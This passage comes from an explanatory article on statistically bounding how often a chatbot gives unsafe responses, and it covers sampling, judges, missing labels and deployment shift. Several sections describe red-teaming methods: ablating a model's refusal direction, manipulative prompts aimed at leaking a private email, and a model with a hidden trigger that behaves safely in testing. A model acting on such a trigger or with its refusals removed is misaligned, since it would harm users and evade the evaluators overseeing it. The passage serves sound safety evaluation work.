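They tested it mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for up to 90,000. Their forecasts of the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

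Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate it without sampling. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses and searched them for keywords. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would fail more than half the time.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, whereas a 95% upper bound can be too low at most 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. For now, their method is useful for warning of problems at scale, but it can't replace the Clopper–Pearson bound in a guarantee.

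Even if the assumption about the tail is wrong, this may not show up in the test data. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 uses an unusual phrasing that makes the chatbot fail 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none of these, in which case they would not affect the fitted line. A deployment with 100,000 prompts would include about five of them.

### Sampling from a less safe model

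Importance sampling is a way to estimate the probability of a rare event by sampling from a different source that produces the event more often. Angell and colleagues apply it to one prompt at a time. They create an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, for instance by partly removing the pattern associated with refusing. They then sample responses from the unsafe version and correct for the fact that it misbehaves more often. If *P*(*y*) is the probability that the original model gives response *y*, and *Q*(*y*) is the same probability for the unsafe version, the estimate from *k* samples is

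(1/*k*) Σ *h*(*yᵢ*) × *P*(*yᵢ*)/*Q*(*yᵢ*)

where *h* is 1 if the judge calls the response harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original gives one particular harmful response once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives it once in five. Among 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful. Each counts for 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original 500 times would most likely have found nothing.

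On five open models, these estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

The evidence for the method's accuracy doesn't cover the rarest events. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with ordinary estimates from 10,000 samples, excluding prompts for which no sample was harmful. Some of their published estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹², are far too low for this comparison to check. Ordinary sampling would need about 600 billion responses, none of them harmful, to show that the true probability is that low.

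The crucial assumption is that the unsafe version can produce every harmful response that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by blending in some of the original model's probabilities, or by switching back to the original partway through a response. But a finite sample may still miss the harmful responses that matter.

Suppose the original model can fail in two ways. Once in 10,000 tries it gives blatant instructions, and nine times in 10,000 it gives plausible advice that contains a dangerous mistake. Removing the refusals raises the rate of blatant instructions to one response in five, but the dangerous mistake now appears only once in 100,000. With 500 samples, there is a 99.5% chance that the mistake never appears, and the estimate is then about one in 10,000, a tenth of the true failure rate. In the remaining 0.5% of runs, a single sample with a very large weight pushes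 the estimate up to about 18%. The estimate is correct on average over all possible runs, but almost every run gives a figure that is much too low.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, proved an exact condition for avoiding this. The weight, *P*/*Q*, of a typical harmful response from the original model, divided by the true failure rate, must be far smaller than the number of samples. For the dangerous mistake, the result is 90/0.001, or 90,000, which is far larger than the 500 samples. The tester can't check the condition without knowing the failure rate and the original model's typical failures, which are what the tester is trying to find out.

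It doesn't help much to estimate the error from how much the weighted samples vary and stop when it is small, as practitioners often do. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that this check will probably indicate success by a sample size that doesn't depend on the problem, even though some problems need far more samples. The sample size in the proof is astronomically large, but the paper also gives a small example in which the check is misleading. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, an estimate from too few samples will probably be too low. The paper suggests checking how much of the total weight comes from the single heaviest sample, but it describes a case in which that fails too.

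In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend the original model with a version that no longer refuses, measure how often several blends comply with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the original. If compliance falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1% with each equal step toward the original, they would predict 0.01% at the next step. In their tests on one small model, this needed up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. However, the tests compared how well the two methods distinguish prompts that sometimes fail from prompts that never failed in 100,000 tries, so they don't show that the predicted rates are accurate to any given margin. They also acknowledge that the straight-line trend is an observation and may break down elsewhere.

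### A lower bound without sampling error

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) avoids sampling error on one side of its bound. The method uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Because the model writes one token at a time, the possible responses to a prompt form a tree, with a branch for each choice of token. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the exact probability that the model will take it.

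The tree is too large to explore fully, so the search starts at the root and repeatedly extends the most promising unfinished response. Nazeri and colleagues compare the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless example responses, then favour branches that are probable and whose activations resemble those of the harmful examples. When the judge calls a partial response harmful, the search stops extending that branch and adds its probability to a running total.

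The total can never exceed the true probability of harm, provided the judge's labels are right. Nazeri and colleagues define harm as something the model's later text can't undo, so every response in a harmful branch is harmful. The branches that the search has cut off don't overlap, so no response is counted twice. If one harmful branch has a probability of 0.2% and another has 0.05%, the model responds harmfully at least 0.25% of the time, and undiscovered harmful branches can only add to that. A poor guess about where to search lowers the total, but the total is still a valid lower bound.

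Nazeri and colleagues ran seven experiments on three small open models, each with one fixed prompt and a budget of about 1,000 tokens. When they asked Llama-3.2-3B for the ingredients of an explosive, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses, and its 95% interval for the probability of one ran from zero to about 5%. With the same budget, the tree search found harmful branches with a total probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁷. Developers can also study the harmful responses that the search produces.

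Many of the bounds were much smaller, some below 10⁻³⁰, so a bound that holds with certainty can be very loose. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B for ways to rob a bank, at a setting that makes its word choice more random, ordinary sampling gave a lower bound of 2.4%. The bound from the tree was about 4 × 10⁻⁹, nearly six million times lower. Sampling works better when harm is common enough to turn up in a few dozen responses.

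The proof also relies completely on the judge. In most of these experiments the judge was a list of keywords, so a response that named a listed chemical while refusing to help would count as harmful. A more careful judge might change its verdict given the full response, for example if a dangerous instruction turned out to be part of a warning. Cutting off the branch early could then overstate the harm.

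A lower bound on harm can refute a safety claim but cannot support one. If a search shows that the chatbot fails at least 20% of the time on a prompt that makes up 1% of traffic, its overall failure rate is at least 0.2%, and a claim that the rate is at most 0.1% is false. If the search finds almost no harm, the chatbot may be safe, or the search may have missed the harmful branches.

The tree can also give an upper bound if the search records the complete responses that the judge labels safe. Suppose the search has found harmful branches with a total probability of 0.1% and complete safe responses with a total probability of 60%. Then the chance of harm is between 0.1% and 40%. The gap is the total probability of the unexplored branches, which affect the bounds in the same way as the chatbot's unlabelled responses.

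### Small samples of prompts

Bounds for one prompt don't cover a population of prompts, so a tester still has to sample. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for this. The user describes a population of prompts, and the program draws independent prompts from it and calculates bounds on how often the model behaves as it should. These bounds apply only to the population the user described.

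In one experiment, Chaudhary and colleagues tried to get two small models to reveal a private email address, using random combinations of manipulative instructions. For each of ten versions of the task, they sampled 50 prompts and used a tool to compute upper and lower bounds for each prompt. The average 95% interval for the chance of keeping the address private ran from 39% to 90% for a Llama model and from 52% to 76% for a Qwen model. These intervals are too wide to show which model is safer. They do refute some claims, such as that Qwen leaks the address less than 24% of the time. More prompts would reduce the sampling error but not the gap between each prompt's upper and lower bounds.

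Chaudhary and colleagues also asked models questions about simulated driving scenes, in sets of 200. When they asked Qwen2-VL whether it was necessary to stop, in clear weather, the interval for its accuracy was 49% to 61%, so it may have done no better than a coin toss. Large differences were still easy to detect. The interval for how often the model correctly said that a right turn was possible was 78% to 88% in clear weather, but only 3% to 10% in heavy rain. A perfect score on 200 scenes would have supported an upper bound of about 1.5% on the error rate.

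## Responses that were not scored or were scored wrongly

The chatbot's 0.30% limit leaves out the 200 unscored responses and any unsafe responses that the judge missed.

### The bound for missing labels

Take the judge's labels as correct for the moment. Every response is either scored or unscored, so the law of total probability splits the failure rate *F* into two parts:

*F* = P(unsafe | scored) × P(scored) + P(unsafe | unscored) × P(unscored)

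The test supplies three of the four numbers on the right. The judge scored 98% of the responses and left 2% unscored, and 20 of the 9,800 scored responses were unsafe. The first product is therefore 20/10,000, or 0.20%. The fourth number is the share of unscored responses that are unsafe. The test provides no information about it, so without an assumption it could be anything from 0 to 1:

0.20% ≤ *F* ≤ 0.20% + 2% = 2.20%

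*Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) gives the general form of this bound, which is sharp. Its width always equals the share of labels that are missing.

Assuming that the unscored responses fail as often as the scored ones gives a single figure, 20/9,800, which also rounds to 0.20%. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", meaning that whether a response gets a label is unrelated to whether it is unsafe. Manski considers it rarely credible for data collected by passive observation, and he finds scientific consensus on it only for ideal randomised experiments. The test data cannot refute it, because the labels that the judge returned are compatible with any failure rate among the unscored responses.

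The company can narrow the range only by obtaining the missing labels or by justifying an assumption about them. As in the first test, running more prompts would not help, because the same share of labels would still be missing. Fixing half of the remaining timeouts would halve the width of the range. Labelling a few unscored responses by hand would narrow it even more. If reviewers drew 50 of the 200 unscored responses at random and found them all safe, they could say with 95% confidence that at most ten of the 200 are unsafe, and the upper end would fall from 2.20% to 0.30%. Labelling 50 responses that the judge had already scored would barely affect the result.

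### Why unscored responses may differ

Judges sometimes fail to return a label because of what the response contains. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for testing the safety of models that handle several media, compared its judge with human reviewers on a sample of 170 items. Thirty had no valid judge label because a content policy had blocked them. These 30 are not a random subset, since the block depends on the text. They could be unusually harmful, or harmless but full of alarming words.

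Benchmarks handle missing labels in different ways, each of which relies on an assumption. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tests models that answer from retrieved documents, using a judge to decide whether each response matches a known unsafe answer. The judge returned an empty label for 5% of 6,920 responses, and the benchmark counted all of these as not matching. The reported match rate is therefore the lower end of a range five percentage points wide.

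*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, leaves disputed responses out of its unsafe-response rate. The result matches the rate for all responses only if the disputed ones are unsafe as often as the rest. The paper also counts three empty responses as safe refusals, which is easier to defend because an empty response gives the user nothing harmful. That reasoning doesn't apply to a response whose label is empty, since the response itself may be long and dangerous.

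### Labels from a judge of unknown accuracy

Let θ be the share of scored responses that are truly unsafe. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) find that when nobody knows how accurate the language models are, labels from one or more of them do not narrow the range of possible values for θ. The identified set still runs from 0 to 1.

A judge that ignored the text and flagged each response with a probability of 0.2% would flag about 20 of the 9,800 responses, whether they were all safe or all unsafe. Adding judges doesn't rule this out, because ten judges that all copied the same random flags would agree perfectly.

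The proof is just as short. Let *p* be the distribution of the votes that the judges cast on a response, *q*₁ the distribution for unsafe responses and *q*₀ the distribution for safe ones. Then

*p* = (1 − θ) *q*₀ + θ *q*₁

Setting *q*₀ = *q*₁ = *p* satisfies this equation for every θ.

To narrow the range, an assumption that unsafe responses get more flags than safe ones has to include how many more. Chen and colleagues consider three formal versions of the assumption, and none of them narrows the range. They all require unsafe responses to get at least as many flags as safe ones, and the judge that flags at random meets that requirement. Requiring strictly more flags would exclude that judge but still allow one that is only slightly better.

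Confidence intervals have the same problem. Suppose a method always reports an interval for θ, and the interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time even when the judge flags responses at random. Chen and colleagues prove that, with such a judge, the method must report the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time, however many responses the judge labels.

### A bound from the judge's minimum accuracy

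Suppose that tests on responses with known labels show that the judge detection rate is at least *a* and the judge specificity is at least *b*. Let *w* be the share of responses that the judge flags. Then

max(0, (*w* + *b* − 1)/*b*) ≤ θ ≤ min(1, *w*/*a*)

The flagged share *w* includes at least *a*θ from unsafe responses, plus any false alarms, so *w* ≥ *a*θ. The judge can flag at most every unsafe response, which contributes θ, and a share 1 − *b* of the safe ones, so *w* ≤ θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*) = 1 − *b* + *b*θ. Solving the first inequality for θ gives the upper end of the bound, and solving the second gives the lower end. The bound is sharp when the judge's only labels are "safe" and "unsafe".

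Chen and colleagues try the method on 1,000 responses, of which experts had found 65.0% toxic. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, all from around 2023, labelled the same responses. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of them, with a detection rate of 0.795 and a specificity of 0.871. GPT-4's labels alone therefore put the toxic share between (0.562 + 0.871 − 1)/0.871 = 0.497 and 0.562/0.795 = 0.707, a range that contains the experts' figure of 0.650. The ranges from the other two models both contain GPT-4's range, so adding their votes does not narrow it.

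| Votes stored | Treatment of the measured accuracy | Range for the toxic share |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's vote, by name | Taken as exact | 0.497 to 0.707 |
| Each model's vote, by name | Allows for calibration error | 0.468 to 0.744 |
| Only the number of flags per response | Taken as exact | 0.348 to 0.731 |
| Only the number of flags per response | Allows for calibration error | 0.308 to 0.788 |

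Calibration error is the sampling error in the measured accuracy. To allow for it, Chen and colleagues replaced all six measured rates with Clopper–Pearson lower limits. They acknowledge that this is still not quite strict, because they measured both accuracy and the flagged shares on the same responses.

Storing only the number of flags widens the range more than calibration error does. A count gives Claude-2's flags the same weight as GPT-4's, even though Claude-2 detected only 34.5% of toxic responses. For a larger set of 28,194 responses, only the counts were available, and the range was 0.554 to 1. A company that uses several judges should therefore keep each judge's label for each response, which costs almost nothing.

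The width of the GPT-4 range comes entirely from assuming only that its detection rate is at least 0.795 and its specificity at least 0.871. If they were exactly those values, the flagged share would fix θ at (*w* + *b* − 1)/(*a* + *b* − 1), or 0.433/0.666, which is 0.650. This estimate matches the true value because the accuracy figures come from the same responses. A judge's accuracy can change a lot on new responses.

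An assumed minimum for a judge's specificity has to come from responses like the ones in the claim. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which studies AI agents that keep a memory of earlier tasks, used Claude Sonnet 3.5 as its judge, and a human annotator checked 855 pairs of responses. The judge's specificity was about 95% on responses written without the memory but 83% on those written with it, where it made 112 false alarms and two misses. Someone who measured specificity on the first kind of response and assumed "at least 95%" for the second would have been wrong, and the lower end of their range would have been too high.

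### The older assumption of independent judges

In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate raters' error rates without knowing any of the true answers. Methods of this kind usually assume that raters err independently. This means that once we know whether a response is unsafe, one rater's mistake does not change the probability that another rater also made one.

This assumption is strong enough to give a single value. Three judges who each vote "safe" or "unsafe" can produce eight patterns of votes. The shares of these patterns add up to 1, so they give seven independent equations. There are seven unknowns: θ, three detection rates and three specificities. If the judges do better than chance, the equations normally have one solution.

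For the 1,000 toxicity responses, solving these equations with the published vote patterns gives a toxic share of 51%, but the true share is 65%. The solution also gives GPT-4 a detection rate of 97%, but its real rate was 79.5%. It still reproduces the shares of all eight patterns exactly, so these errors can't be detected from the votes alone.

The expert labels show that the three judges tended to make the same mistakes. All three missed the same 14.2% of the toxic responses, whereas independent errors would have produced an overlap of about 4.5% (0.205 × 0.338 × 0.655). All three also flagged the same 4.3% of the non-toxic responses, compared with about 0.3% if their errors had been independent. The equations treat agreement among the judges as evidence that they are right, so shared mistakes make the judges look more accurate than they are.

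Chen and colleagues drop the independence assumption because language models share training text, benchmarks, synthetic data, and alignment methods, and are sometimes trained on each other's outputs. If three models learned from the same web pages that a dangerous home remedy is harmless, all three will label a response that recommends it safe. A fourth model with the same background would add little information.

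Newer models also tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.56 on RewardBench, a general benchmark, and 0.60 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety benchmark. By a standard formula, *n* judges with an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges, so three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

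The three models were right 92% of the time on RewardBench, but their errors were still not independent. Adjusting for how hard the items were for weaker models hardly changed the correlations among frontier models. Hossain and colleagues say their experiment does not identify the cause. Shared training data remains a plausible explanation, but nobody has isolated its effect.

When judges share errors, more sophisticated ways of combining their votes recover little of the lost accuracy. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences relate to each other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Majority voting was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if the errors had been independent. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting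 closed at most 11% of such gaps, even with access to the correct answers. These were not safety labels, but the toxicity data show the same pattern.

### The chatbot's judge

The company assumes a detection rate of at least 0.80, so the 20 unsafe responses that the judge found are at least 80% of those it scored. At most 20/0.80, or 25, of the scored responses are therefore unsafe. Adding the 200 unscored responses gives an upper bound of 225 in 10,000, and the lower bound stays where it was:

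0.20% ≤ *F* ≤ 2.25%

Missing labels raise the upper end of the range by two percentage points, and the judge's misses raise it by only 0.05. Sampling error would add about another 0.25 points.

Economists faced the same two problems early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when most people had not been tested and the tests missed some infections. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020) derived bounds on the share of people infected. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) agreed with the general approach but objected to assuming limits on a test's predictive value, such as the share of people with negative results who are infected. Such a limit already implies a limit on how common the infection is, which is what the analyst is trying to estimate. For the chatbot, assuming that at most 0.05% of unflagged responses are unsafe would similarly come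 close to assuming the failure rate. An analyst can avoid this by assuming a detection rate of at least 0.80 instead, because a judge can detect 80% of unsafe responses whether they are rare or common.

#### False alarms

The lower end of the range depends on people having checked the flags. Suppose nobody had, and the company relied on the judge's specificity. The calibrated bound for the 9,800 scored responses would then be:

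| Specificity is at least | False alarms possible in 9,800 safe responses | Lower bound on the unsafe share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.20% |
| 99.9% | about 10 | 0.10% |
| 99.8% | about 20 | 0.004% |
| 99.5% | 49 | 0% |
| 95% | 490 | 0% |

When failures are rare, nearly all responses are safe, so even a tiny false-alarm rate can account for every flag. The lower bound reaches zero once the specificity floor drops below 1 − *w*, or about 99.8%. Judges often have lower specificity than that. *Remembering More, Risking More* reports 95% and 83%.

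Reading the flagged responses solves the problem and takes little work, since there are only 20. Chen and colleagues prove that if at least a share ρ of the flagged responses are truly unsafe, then θ is at least ρ*w*. The reviewers confirmed all 20, so ρ is 1. If they had confirmed only 15, the lower bound on *F* would be 0.15%.

#### Missed failures

The detection rate is harder to establish. The 20 confirmed failures can't show how many the judge misses, because they are all ones it caught. The company needs unsafe responses that it identified in some other way, such as from user complaints. If the judge catches all of 14 such responses, the company can claim a detection rate of at least 0.80 with 95% confidence. If the judge misses one, the same claim requires 22 responses in total. The examples should also resemble the chatbot's real failures, because a judge that catches every recipe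 for poison may still miss a wrong dose in a polite, well-organised answer.

Testers often report a judge's overall agreement with human reviewers, but this is a poor substitute for counting misses and false alarms separately. In *DailySafe* (2026), for instance, Claude Opus 5.5 matched human safety decisions in 269 of 300 cases, but that figure doesn't show how many of the 31 disagreements were misses and how many were false alarms. Overall agreement can be badly misleading when failures are rare. A judge that never flagged anything would be right about roughly 99.8% of the chatbot's responses, yet its detection rate would be zero.

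Reviewers can also look directly for cases an automated system missed. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with a mental-health chatbot, had clinicians review 600 conversations drawn at random, whether or not the automated system had flagged them, without seeing the system's labels. The study reported a rule-of-three limit on missed cases, which is 0.5% for 600 conversations.

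This method needs no assumption about the detection rate, but its bound is looser when failures are rare. If the company's reviewers read 600 of the 9,780 unflagged responses and found them all safe, nearly 50 of the rest could still be unsafe. The upper bound on *F* would then be about 2.7%, compared with 2.25% under the detection-rate assumption, and a cautious company could publish both bounds.

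#### Errors in the human labels

All of this assumes the reviewers' labels are correct. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) studies medical tests whose accuracy researchers measured against another imperfect test. If the reference test's errors leave a range of possible detection rates and specificities, they also leave a range for the share of people with the disease.

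Human reviewers can disagree a lot. *MUSE* measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. At one cut-off on its judge's five-level scale, kappa was 0.56 between two human annotators and 0.61 between the judge and the human labels. At another cut-off, the values were 0.69 and 0.57 respectively. Disagreement like this is the reason for tying the chatbot's unsafe event to written guidelines.

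### A certificate for the judge

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) proves upper limits on how often a judge is wrong. PAC-Bayes theory bounds a model's error on new data by combining its error on the training data with a penalty for complexity. The penalty is small when a short string of bits can describe what the model learned, because a short string leaves little room for memorising the examples.

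The method fine-tunes guardrail models, which are language models already trained to label text safe or unsafe, on a new set of safety labels. Fine-tuning changes each model so little that, in one case, about 80 bits describe the change. The penalty depends on the number of these bits per labelled example. The same examples are used for training and for the certificate, which holds with 95% confidence.

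On BeaverTails, a dataset with about 300,000 labelled training responses, the best certified limits on the five judges' error rates were 16.9% to 22.6%, close to the 16.2% to 21.3% measured on separate test data. On Egida, with only 792 labelled examples, the certified limits were 36% to 40%, while the measured error rates were 14% to 20%. A standard fine-tuning method produced more accurate judges, but its adjustments took so many bits to describe that the certified limit was 100%.

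Each certificate covers responses from a fixed generator to a fixed population of prompts. For BeaverTails, the generator is Alpaca-7B, a small, old model. If the generator, its settings, its system prompt or the prompt population changes, the certificate no longer applies, and recomputing it requires labelled responses from the new source. The prompts may include attacks, as they do in Egida, as long as future prompts come from the same distribution.

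The company could get a similar guarantee by testing a finished judge on labelled responses kept out of training. Lamb and colleagues compared the two approaches. Their certificates were tighter when the held-out share was very small, but holding out about 10% of the examples gave a tighter guarantee on the two smallest datasets, and about 1% was enough on another dataset. The certificates are therefore most useful to someone who can't spare labelled examples for a separate test.

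Neither approach, used this way, bounds the detection rate, because an overall error rate mixes misses with false alarms. If the company had a certificate that its own judge's error rate was at most 16.9% on its own chatbot and prompts, all the errors could still be misses. The unsafe share of the scored responses could then be as high as 0.2% + 16.9%, or about 17%. To match the bound the company gets from a detection rate of at least 0.80, the certificate would have to limit the error rate to about 0.05%.

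## When deployment differs from the test

The chatbot's upper limit of 2.25% applies to last month's traffic. The company needs a limit for next month, when it will launch the chatbot in a new country and existing users may ask about different things. To extend the limit to next month, the company has to assume something about how far traffic can change.

### New traffic and reweighted traffic

Suppose a share *d* of next month's prompts is of a kind that last month's logs don't contain, and the rest fails no more often than last month's traffic did. If *U* is last month's upper bound, next month's failure rate is at most

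(1 − *d*)*U* + *d*

The last term covers the worst case, in which every new prompt gets an unsafe response. With *d* at 5%, the chatbot's bound rises from 2.25% to 0.95 × 2.25% + 5%, or 7.1%, which is above the operator's limit of 5%. The lower end of the range falls only from 0.20% to 0.19%. A reader who finds a 100% failure rate absurd can use a lower one, which is a form of sensitivity analysis.

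The company could instead assume that no kind of prompt becomes more than *G* times as common. If kind *k* made up a share *wₖ* of last month's traffic and fails at rate *fₖ*, its share next month is at most *Gwₖ*. The new failure rate is then at most Σ *Gwₖfₖ*, which is *G* times the old one, so the bound is

min(1, *G* × *U*)

The chatbot's limit is 4.5% when *G* is 2 and 6.75% when *G* is 3. Users rarely repeat a prompt word for word, so this assumption has to be about kinds of prompt, and the failure rate within each kind has to stay the same.

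Knowing the failure rate for each kind of question can tighten the reweighting bound. In the earlier example, questions about a child's dose made up 1% of traffic and failed 10% of the time, while the rest failed 0.1% of the time. The overall failure rate was about 0.2%, so *G* = 2 gives a bound of 0.4%. But routine questions already make up 99% of traffic, so their share can't double. In the worst case, the share of questions about a child's dose doubles to 2%, and the overall failure rate is 2% × 10% + 98% × 0.1%, or about 0.3%.

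The new-traffic bound suits a launch in a new country or the release of a new feature. No value of *G* can cover a kind of prompt that was absent last month, because its share of traffic has grown by an infinite factor. The reweighting bound is more credible for a service with settled users whose interests change, as when a flu season doubles the questions about fever medicine. If new kinds of prompt arrive while the existing ones are reweighted, the bound is (1 − *d*)*GU* + *d*. For the chatbot, with *G* at 2 and *d* at 5%, that is 9.3%.

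The choice of assumption also affects which further work is worth doing. If reviewers labelled 50 random unscored responses and found them all safe, *U* would fall to 0.35%. The reweighting bound for *G* = 2 would then drop from 4.5% to 0.7%. But the new-traffic bound would only drop from 7.1% to 5.3%, so for the launch the company needs prompts from the new country.

### What logs can test

A company with a year of logs can estimate *d* in advance by treating each month as the test and the following month as deployment. If new kinds of prompt never made up more than 3% of a month's traffic, 5% is a cautious value of *d* for an ordinary month, but not for a launch. Once the new month begins, the company can estimate *d* from live prompts. If reviewers sort 600 random live prompts and find 18 of a new kind, the Clopper–Pearson 95% upper bound on *d* is 4.4%.

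The result depends on how finely the reviewers sort the prompts. Almost every prompt is new if they sort by exact wording, and none is if they use one big category. Broad categories can also hide a change. For example, questions about children's doses might stay at 1% of traffic while the share of them about newborns grows from a tenth to a half. Narrow categories contain few prompts, so their growth rates are noisy. With hundreds of categories, a few will go from two prompts to eight by chance.

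Even a well-supported value of *G* applies only to traffic as a whole. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow. An owner in a snowy region drives through snow on nearly every trip. Similarly, a parent who uses the chatbot only to ask about a child's dose sends only prompts of a kind that makes up 1% of all traffic, so *G* is 100 for that parent and the bound is useless.

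### Conformal prediction

Some safety claims are about the next case, such as whether a filter will catch the next unsafe response. Conformal prediction can support such a claim by using past cases with known answers to set a threshold.

Suppose a filter gives every response a risk score. The company scores 20 responses that people confirmed as unsafe, then sets the filter to block any response that scores at least as high as the second-lowest of those 20. If the next unsafe response is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined ranking, it has a 2/21 (9.5%) chance of scoring below the threshold, so the filter has at least a 90% chance of catching it.

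This argument holds even if the score can't tell safe responses from unsafe ones. If the scores were random, the filter would still catch 90% of unsafe responses, but it would also block about 90% of safe ones.

The argument requires the 20 old cases and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that the 21 cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from one population meet this condition, but the chatbot's cases probably don't, even without a launch. The judge flagged all 20 confirmed failures, and an unsafe response that gets past the judge may get past the filter too.

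#### What weaker assumptions cost

If the company knows how the mix of cases will change, it can reweight the old cases to match. Suppose four of the 20 failures concern children's doses, and these are about to become four times as common relative to the others. Each of the four then counts as four cases. Uneven weights make the sample less informative. These 20 cases provide about as much information as 13 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of their squares).

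The next failure about a child's dose is even harder to cover. Its weight is 4 out of a total of 36, or 11%. The method has to allow for the possibility that the new case has the lowest score of all, and this possibility alone now exceeds the permitted 10%. So the only threshold with a 90% guarantee is one that blocks every response on the subject. Reweighting cannot help with a kind of failure that has no old cases.

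If the company knows only a limit on the change, the guarantee weakens in the same way as the bound on the failure rate. When 5% of unsafe responses are of a new kind, the chance of a miss rises from 10% to at most 14.5%. When no kind becomes more than twice as common, it rises to at most 20%. Another common limit is on total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between two populations. Srivastava notes that a shift of τ on this measure changes an estimated risk by at most τ, so a 5% shift raises the chance of a miss to at most 15%. This is slightly worse than 14.5% because the shift could remove only cases that the filter would have caught.

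The company can compensate by choosing a stricter threshold if it has enough old cases. If it blocks everything that scores at least as high as the lowest of the 20, the chance of a miss is 1/21, and doubling that gives 9.5%. To guarantee a 90% chance of catching a failure when a kind of failure can triple, it would need at least 29 old cases.

### Counting responses until the first unsafe one

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to the number of responses a model gives to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. For most prompts, a tester runs out of budget before seeing an unsafe response, and learns only that this number is higher than the number of responses sampled. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and the paper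 uses their methods.

The method gives a lower bound for each prompt, which should be correct for 90% of new prompts. It doesn't assume that successive responses to a prompt are independent, so it can cover a user who changes tactics after each refusal. It still assumes that the prompts are independent draws from one population.

In the main experiment, Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, completed 99,442 half-sentences from a dataset designed to measure toxicity, and an automatic classifier labelled the completions. Half of these prompts, with 500 responses each, were used to train a second model to predict when the first toxic response will come. A fifth of the prompts were used to calibrate those predictions, and another fifth to test them. The experiment took about 30 million responses.

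To save money during calibration, Davidov and colleagues sampled some prompts many times and skipped others, using selection probabilities that they set before seeing any responses. A prompt with a one-in-four chance of selection then counts four times. They know these weights exactly, which a company guessing at next month's traffic does not, yet large weights still weaken the guarantee. With 95% confidence, the share of new prompts for which the bound is correct is at least

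90% − √((2γ² + 5) × ln 20 / *n*)

where γ is the largest possible weight and *n* is the number of calibration prompts, here about 19,900. If every weight is 1, the guaranteed share is about 87%. If weights can reach 10 it is about 72%, and if they can reach 50 it is about 3%. For this reason, Davidov and colleagues cap the weights.

In five runs, their bounds were correct for close to 90% of test prompts at every budget they tried, and larger budgets gave higher bounds. The uncalibrated predictions were too cautious on this dataset, but on simulated data they were correct less than 90% of the time. A cruder way of using the budget gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

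Because Davidov and colleagues split one dataset at random, their calibration and test prompts came from the same population. Their experiment confirms that the method works when this assumption holds, but they acknowledge that a shift in prompts could break it. They also warn that the 90% is an average over all prompts, so it may not hold for the prompts with the highest bounds. A company that allowed unlimited retries only on those prompts therefore couldn't rely on the 90% guarantee.

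### Hidden triggers

Reweighting can't correct for behaviour that never appeared in the tests. Srivastava studies a model with a hidden trigger, a property of the input that switches the model to unsafe behaviour. The trigger is present in at most a share ε of test prompts but at least a share δ of deployment prompts. On all other prompts, the model responds exactly as a safe model would.

Let *L* be the difference that the trigger makes to the failure rate. A tester runs *m* random test prompts and uses the responses to estimate the failure rate in deployment. Whatever method the tester uses, the expected error on either the safe model or the unsafe one is at least

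(δ*L*/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

The second factor is the chance that no test prompt contains the trigger. If none does, the two models produce the same results, so the tester has to give the same estimate for both. But their true failure rates differ by at least δ*L*, so the tester's errors on the two models add up to at least δ*L*. This reasoning supports a bound twice as large as the published one, because Srivastava's proof leaves out some of the error.

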